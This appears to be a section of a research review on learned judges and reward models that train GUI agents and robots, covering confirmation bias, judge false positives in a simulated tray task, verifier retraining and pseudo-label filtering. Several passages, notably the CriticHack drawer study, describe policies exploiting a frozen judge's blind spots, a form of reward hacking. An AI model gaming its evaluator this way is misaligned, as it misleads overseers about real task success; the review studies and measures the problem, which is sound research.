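*UI-Genie*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), retrains both the agent and its reward model over three rounds. The reward model scores individual actions as well as whole attempts on a phone. Its first training set needs no new human labels because the labels come from rule-based checks, correct recordings that the researchers deliberately corrupted, and wrong actions chosen because they are hard to tell from right ones. The reward model then guides the agent's search for solutions and judges the outcomes, and the resulting attempts help train both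 models for the next round.

Confirmation bias can occur in this loop. If the agent is asked to set an alarm for weekdays but sets it for every day, and the reward model accepts the attempt, both may train on the mistake. The early rule-based labels counteract this only if they include similar mistakes. Better scores on outside benchmarks show that the agent has improved overall, but not whether the labels became more accurate from one round to the next. Checking that would take labels from outside the loop for a sample of attempts from each round.

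*MagicGUI-RMS* (2026) uses two reward models, one specialised in screen tasks and one for general use. They identify wrong actions and propose better ones, and the corrected examples go back into training. The second model can catch mistakes that the first would have let into the training data, unless both have the same weakness.

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to judge each step an agent takes as it explores unfamiliar software. The agent learns to repeat the steps judged correct and avoid those judged wrong. Its success rate across five programs rose from 11.3% to 34.5%. Like the robot results, this figure measures the agent's performance rather than the judge's accuracy.

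Tests of fixed judges suggest which mistakes are likely. *OSReward* (2026) compares judges on several sets of recorded attempts, including some from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. On the OSWorld attempts, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. Accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on attempts longer than 16 steps, and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. *OSReward* attributes this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that a long task is complete.

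The explanation is plausible, but when the researchers varied the number of screenshots from 1 to 16, each judge's accuracy moved by two or three points with no clear trend. Perhaps long attempts were too small a part of that test to affect the average, or the judges made poor use of the additional images. Letting the judges reason before answering raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 2.8 points and the strongest's by only 0.4.

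If an agent learned from judges like these, errors would be most likely to become entrenched in long tasks. An improving agent also attempts long tasks more often, so the average false positive rate could rise even if the judge stayed the same. A fixed test set can't show this rise because its mix of short and long attempts never changes.

Human labels for these tasks can also be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a re-check of AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent recordings with human verdicts. An expert reviewed 30 attempts that had seemed to be clear successes and judged eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. Because the sample is small, the true error rate among such attempts could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. If a judge correctly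 rejected those eight attempts, the human labels would count them as false negatives. If engineers then retrained the judge to match the labels, it would learn to accept failed attempts like these.

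## Simulator audits of which failures remain as a robot improves

A simulator records where every object ends up, so each attempt can be labeled independently of the judge with almost no extra work. Researchers can therefore check a judge's verdicts on every attempt a robot makes while it learns, instead of on a fixed benchmark. Guan and colleagues did this in the tray task. Their judge stayed frozen and supplied none of the training labels, yet it missed a larger share of the trained robot's failures than of the untrained robot's.

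### The tray experiment

The cube is 4 cm wide, and the tray's rim stands 2 cm above its floor. An attempt succeeds only if the cube rests on the tray floor and the gripper has let go. In a hover, the gripper still holds the cube more than 6 mm above the floor. The judge is the vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B. It receives one final image from a low camera in front of the tray and is asked whether the robot completed the task, which it answers with yes or no.

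The policy is a set of probability distributions over the settings of a scripted controller, such as where to carry the cube, how far to lower it and whether to open the gripper. In each round, the system draws 100 settings, tries each in a new scene and refits the distributions to the attempts it keeps. Guan and colleagues compared three versions:

- **No learning** draws from the initial distributions throughout.
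- **Refitting on everything** keeps all 100 attempts, good or bad.
- **Training on true successes** keeps only the attempts that the simulator confirms.

They ran each version with 20 random seeds and counted 500 attempts per run, from the five rounds after the first.

| Average over 20 runs | No learning | Refitting on everything | Training on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
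| Hovers | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

The third and fourth rows move in opposite directions when the robot trains on true successes, because misses per attempt equal the failure rate multiplied by the miss rate (the share of those failures that the judge accepts). Without learning, 15.9% × 31.1% gives about 5.0%. With learning, 1.8% × 50.0% gives about 0.9%. The products match only roughly because each figure is an average over runs. Hovers became nine times rarer while the miss rate rose by a factor of 1.6, so undetected hovers fell to about a sixth of their level without learning. The trained robot is plainly better if the only goal is fewer bad placements, but the judge has become less useful for finding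 the failures that remain.

The miss rate rose by 18.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1). The trained robot hovered only 175 times in 10,000 attempts, and between 4 and 15 times in any one run, so individual runs are weak evidence. Guan and colleagues also designed this comparison after seeing similar results in earlier runs and reused the seed numbers, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

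### The tray rim

To test whether the judge misses hovers because the tray wall hides the gap beneath the cube, Guan and colleagues made the robot hold the cube at set heights in 40 scenes. The judge accepted none of the 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it. It rejected all of the same below-rim hovers when the camera was directly overhead and accepted all of them when the camera was at an oblique angle.

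The judge's acceptance rate for each kind of hover hardly changed during the main experiment. Below the rim, it accepted 86% of the untrained robot's hovers and 90% of the trained robot's. Above the rim, it accepted 6% and 5%. If only the mix of heights had changed, the judge would have accepted about 48% of the trained robot's hovers. It actually accepted 49%, pooled over all runs. Nearly all of the rise in overall acceptance therefore came from a larger share of the remaining hovers being below the rim.

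The original fixed test had not revealed the problem. The judge rejected all 32 of the test's tray-task hovers, which were all above the rim, so under the study's rules it had no blind spot on this task and camera. In a later set of runs that used the judge to select training data, 81% of the failures it accepted were hovers.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, to check maths solutions by different models. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, whose mistakes were less often obvious slips such as self-contradictions. This comparison is between two separate models rather than one model before and after training. *Checking the Checkers* notes that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much a fixed test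 understates the false positives a policy comes to produce.

### How much comes from refitting

Refitting on all rollouts did not change the success rate but raised the miss rate by 10.3 points. Keeping only true successes raised the miss rate by another 8.6 points, so more than half of the total increase occurred without selection.

Part of the reason is the shape of the distributions. The controller initially chose release heights uniformly between 4 and 50 mm, so about 35% were below 20 mm. The refitted distribution favours low heights, so even a perfect fit to the initial heights would raise that share to about 41% before any learning took place. Repeated refitting on small samples probably moved the share further.

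Another design choice explains why the trained robot still hovered. The system capped the probability of opening the gripper at 98%, and training on true successes reached that cap in every later round. The robot therefore still held on to the cube in about 2% of attempts, close to the 1.8% that ended in a hover. Those attempts used the same heights as the successful releases, so when the robot learned to release lower, it also hovered lower. A neural network might not link the release and hover heights this way. Guan and colleagues suggest removing the cap or giving the two actions separate heights, but have not run either test.

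The experiment shows that a judge's miss rate can change as the robot learns, even when the labels are correct and the judge is frozen. It covers only one judge, one task and one camera, so it can't show how often this happens.

### When the judge chooses the training data

In separate experiments, the robot trained on whatever the judge accepted, and the judge again stayed frozen. The experiments covered all eight combinations of two judges, two tasks (the tray and stacking one cube on another) and two cameras.

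In seven of the settings, the judge had tended to accept certain kinds of failure on the fixed test. Training on the judge's verdicts usually left more of these failures than training on the true outcomes did, by up to 14 points. They still became rarer than at the start in six of the seven settings. In the seventh, where the smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, viewed the tray from the front, they rose by 7.8 points. On the fixed test, that judge had accepted every true success and all 17 cubes lying behind the tray, so training on its verdicts did not favor one over the other.

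A permutation control tested whether it matters which failures a judge accepts, or only how many. After each round, the researchers shuffled the verdicts among the true successes, and separately among the true failures. This kept the numbers of false positives and false negatives the same, but the mistakes were no longer concentrated in particular kinds of attempt.

In four of the eight settings, clearly more of the targeted failures remained with real verdicts than with shuffled ones, by 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points. The largest difference was again with the smaller judge and the front view of the tray, where the cube ended up behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts with real verdicts and 1.2% with shuffled ones. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that systematic errors do more damage than random ones.

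The other four differences, from 0.2 to 1.6 points, were too small to distinguish from chance with five runs per setting. One of them came from the setting used in the main tray experiment, where hovers ended at 3.2% with real verdicts and 3.0% with shuffled ones. The control also matches the number of errors only within a round. Once the two policies differ, they produce different attempts, and the judge may make more errors on one set than on the other.

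### CriticHack, the closest robotic comparison

Luo and colleagues, whose robot opened the wrong drawer in *CriticHack*, trained a neural policy directly on a frozen judge's scores. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measurement of how far the right drawer had opened. They also ran policies trained each way on a real arm. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

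| | Success | Wrong drawer opened | Wrong drawer, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 17% |
| Simulation: trained on the judge (Robometer) | 27.4% | 25.0% | 34% |
| Simulation: trained on the true measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 23% |
| Real arm: before training | 10.8% | 8.3% | 9% |
| Real arm: trained on the judge | 17.5% | 24.2% | 29% |
| Real arm: trained on the true measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

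Training the policy with Robometer as the judge made it better at the task but also made it open the wrong drawer much more often. Neither the success rate nor Robometer's overall accuracy would have revealed this. Given a random success and a random failure by the untrained policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was high because most failures were fumbles, which Robometer scored low.

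This is exploitation, which can raise the share of failures that a judge finds hard by making those failures more common. Coverage shift can raise the same share by making easy failures rarer, and the rows for the true measurement hint at this in a neural policy. In simulation, wrong-drawer failures rose from 17% to 23% of all failures, mainly because other failures disappeared. The real arm had only 10 and 12 wrong-drawer failures in the same comparison, too few to establish a change.

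Luo and colleagues found that they could predict exploitation before training. An engineer runs the untrained policy once, labels the outcomes and compares the judge's average score for wrong-object attempts with its average for the attempts they might replace. On the drawer task, wrong-object attempts averaged 0.61 and the others 0.32, a clear warning of exploitation. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. A system that retrains its judge would have to repeat the check after every round, because each result applies to one judge and one policy.

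They also built a judge that was less prone to the problem, a small classifier trained on 384 attempts with simulator labels. Three quarters of the attempts came from policies from earlier stages of development, including some trained against learned rewards. From a different starting policy, training with this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures, whereas training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. Recent failures can therefore be good training data for a judge when the labels come from a source other than the judge, such as a simulator.

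### What retraining on the remaining failures would do

Neither study retrained a judge on its own verdicts, so what follows is inference. Suppose an engineer retrained the tray judge on the trained robot's attempts, using the judge's own verdicts as labels. Of the 175 hovers in the 10,000 attempts, the judge would label 86 as successes and 89 as failures. The untrained robot's attempts gave 1,095 hovers labelled as failures. A round of 100 attempts by the trained robot would supply, on average, less than one.

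The labels would be least accurate on the attempts where the judge most needs correcting. Of the 91 hovers below the rim, 82 (90%) would enter the training set wrongly labelled as successes. In the earlier near-miss model, a judge that starts out accepting this large a share of near misses moves towards accepting all of them.

The damage could be smaller in practice, because the 86 mislabelled hovers would make up only about 1% of the accepted attempts and might barely change a large pretrained model. Liang and colleagues removed the tenth of their reward model's pseudo-labels that were wrong and saw almost no difference. But those labels came from a fixed collection of answers, whereas nearly all of the tray judge's mistakes involve one kind of image.

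One experiment outside robotics did retrain a verifier on an improved policy's output. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, used language models that propose signal-processing pipelines for heart recordings. The verifier checks that a pipeline is valid and stays within limits on time, computation and memory. As the language models improved, violations became rare, and for one model, Llama, none remained in any set of candidates that the researchers could evaluate.

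Cieślak and Łubiński retrained two kinds of verifier on the improved output of two language models, then tested them on output from before the improvement. The score is the probability that a verifier ranks a compliant pipeline above a violating one. All four verifiers began at 1.000.

| Data used for retraining | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
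|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output, labelled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New output, labelled correctly for the requirement | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus an equal amount of old output | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second row shows the effect of narrowing alone, because every label is correct. Three verifiers barely got worse, but one lost much of its ability to recognise violations. Restoring old output prevented this loss. In the first row, the labels were correct for a different question, and all four verifiers got worse. The verifiers were small and were retrained once, and none used its own verdicts as labels.

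### How filters narrow the data further

Many systems filter pseudo-labels before retraining on them. SAVE, the reward-model method of Wang and colleagues, uses a confidence filter and also discards any group in which every attempt received the same label.

An invented example, with hover counts close to those in the tray experiment, shows how two such rules interact. Assume the following:

- The judge rejects every hover above the rim and accepts nine in ten below it.
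- It is confident about three quarters of the hovers above the rim and two thirds of the ones it wrongly accepts, but never about a below-rim hover that it correctly rejects.
- All other attempts are successes that it accepts with confidence.
- The attempts come in 1,000 groups of ten, with the hovers spread at random.

| Hovers in 10,000 attempts | Untrained robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
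| Above the rim / below the rim | 1,100 / 500 | 80 / 90 |
| Labelled failure / labelled success | 1,150 / 450 | 89 / 81 |
| After the confidence filter | 825 / 300 | 60 / 54 |
| After discarding one-sided groups | 825 / 162 | 60 / 3 |

In the trained robot's data, the confidence filter removes the nine below-rim hovers that the judge correctly labelled as failures, so all the remaining below-rim hovers are labelled as successes.

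Discarding one-sided groups then removes nearly all of the wrong labels, because a group with nine successes and one hover mislabelled as a success looks unanimous. This keeps the judge from training on most of its mistakes, but it also leaves almost no below-rim hovers to learn from. Only about 58 of the 1,000 groups survive, compared with 577 for the untrained robot. An engineer who checked the surviving labels would find 60 of 63 hovers labelled correctly (95%), but across all the trained robot's hovers, the judge labels only 89 of 170 correctly (52%).

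SAVE's moving anchor and gradually loosening filter partly protect it against this, but majority voting has no protection once all of a model's answers agree. A lack of informative examples may also explain SER's weak second loop.

A stricter filter has mixed effects on the policy as well. In three of Guan and colleagues' settings, raising the judge's acceptance threshold increased final success by about 11 points. In another, the stricter threshold kept only about a third of the true successes in the fixed test, and final success fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. When the judge was asked to confirm each acceptance from a second camera, final success was between 93.8% and 97.4% in all eight settings. The second view supplied evidence that the first one lacked, but it required another image and another query.

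Reusing old failures could also restore some of the lost range, provided that their labels come from a source other than the judge. The tray judge accepted 431 of the untrained robot's 499 below-rim hovers, so reusing its old labels would repeat that mistake. Random sampling requires more new labels as the robot improves. Finding 100 below-rim hovers would take about 2,000 labelled attempts by the untrained robot and about 11,000 by the trained one.

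Collecting failures takes less effort when researchers produce them on purpose, as Guan and colleagues did when they made the robot hold the cube below the rim. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) gives some evidence that such failures are also more useful as training data. It compares two sets of 140 failures for training a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. A measure of the model's over-optimism about failed attempts started at 79.1%. Training on fresh failures by the policy reduced it to 66.9%, while training on counterfactual failures, constructed to contrast with successes, reduced it to 46.9%. The two sets came from different pools, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.
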